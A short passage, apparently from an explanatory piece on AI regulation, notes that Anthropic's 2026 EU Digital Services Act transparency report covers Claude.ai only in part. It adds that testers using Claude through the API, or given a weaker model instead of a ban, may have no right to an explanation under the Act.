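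These rules may cover only part of an AI service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is about Claude.ai and treats only some aspects of it as within the Act's scope. A tester who uses Claude through the API, or who gets a weaker model rather than a ban, may therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act.
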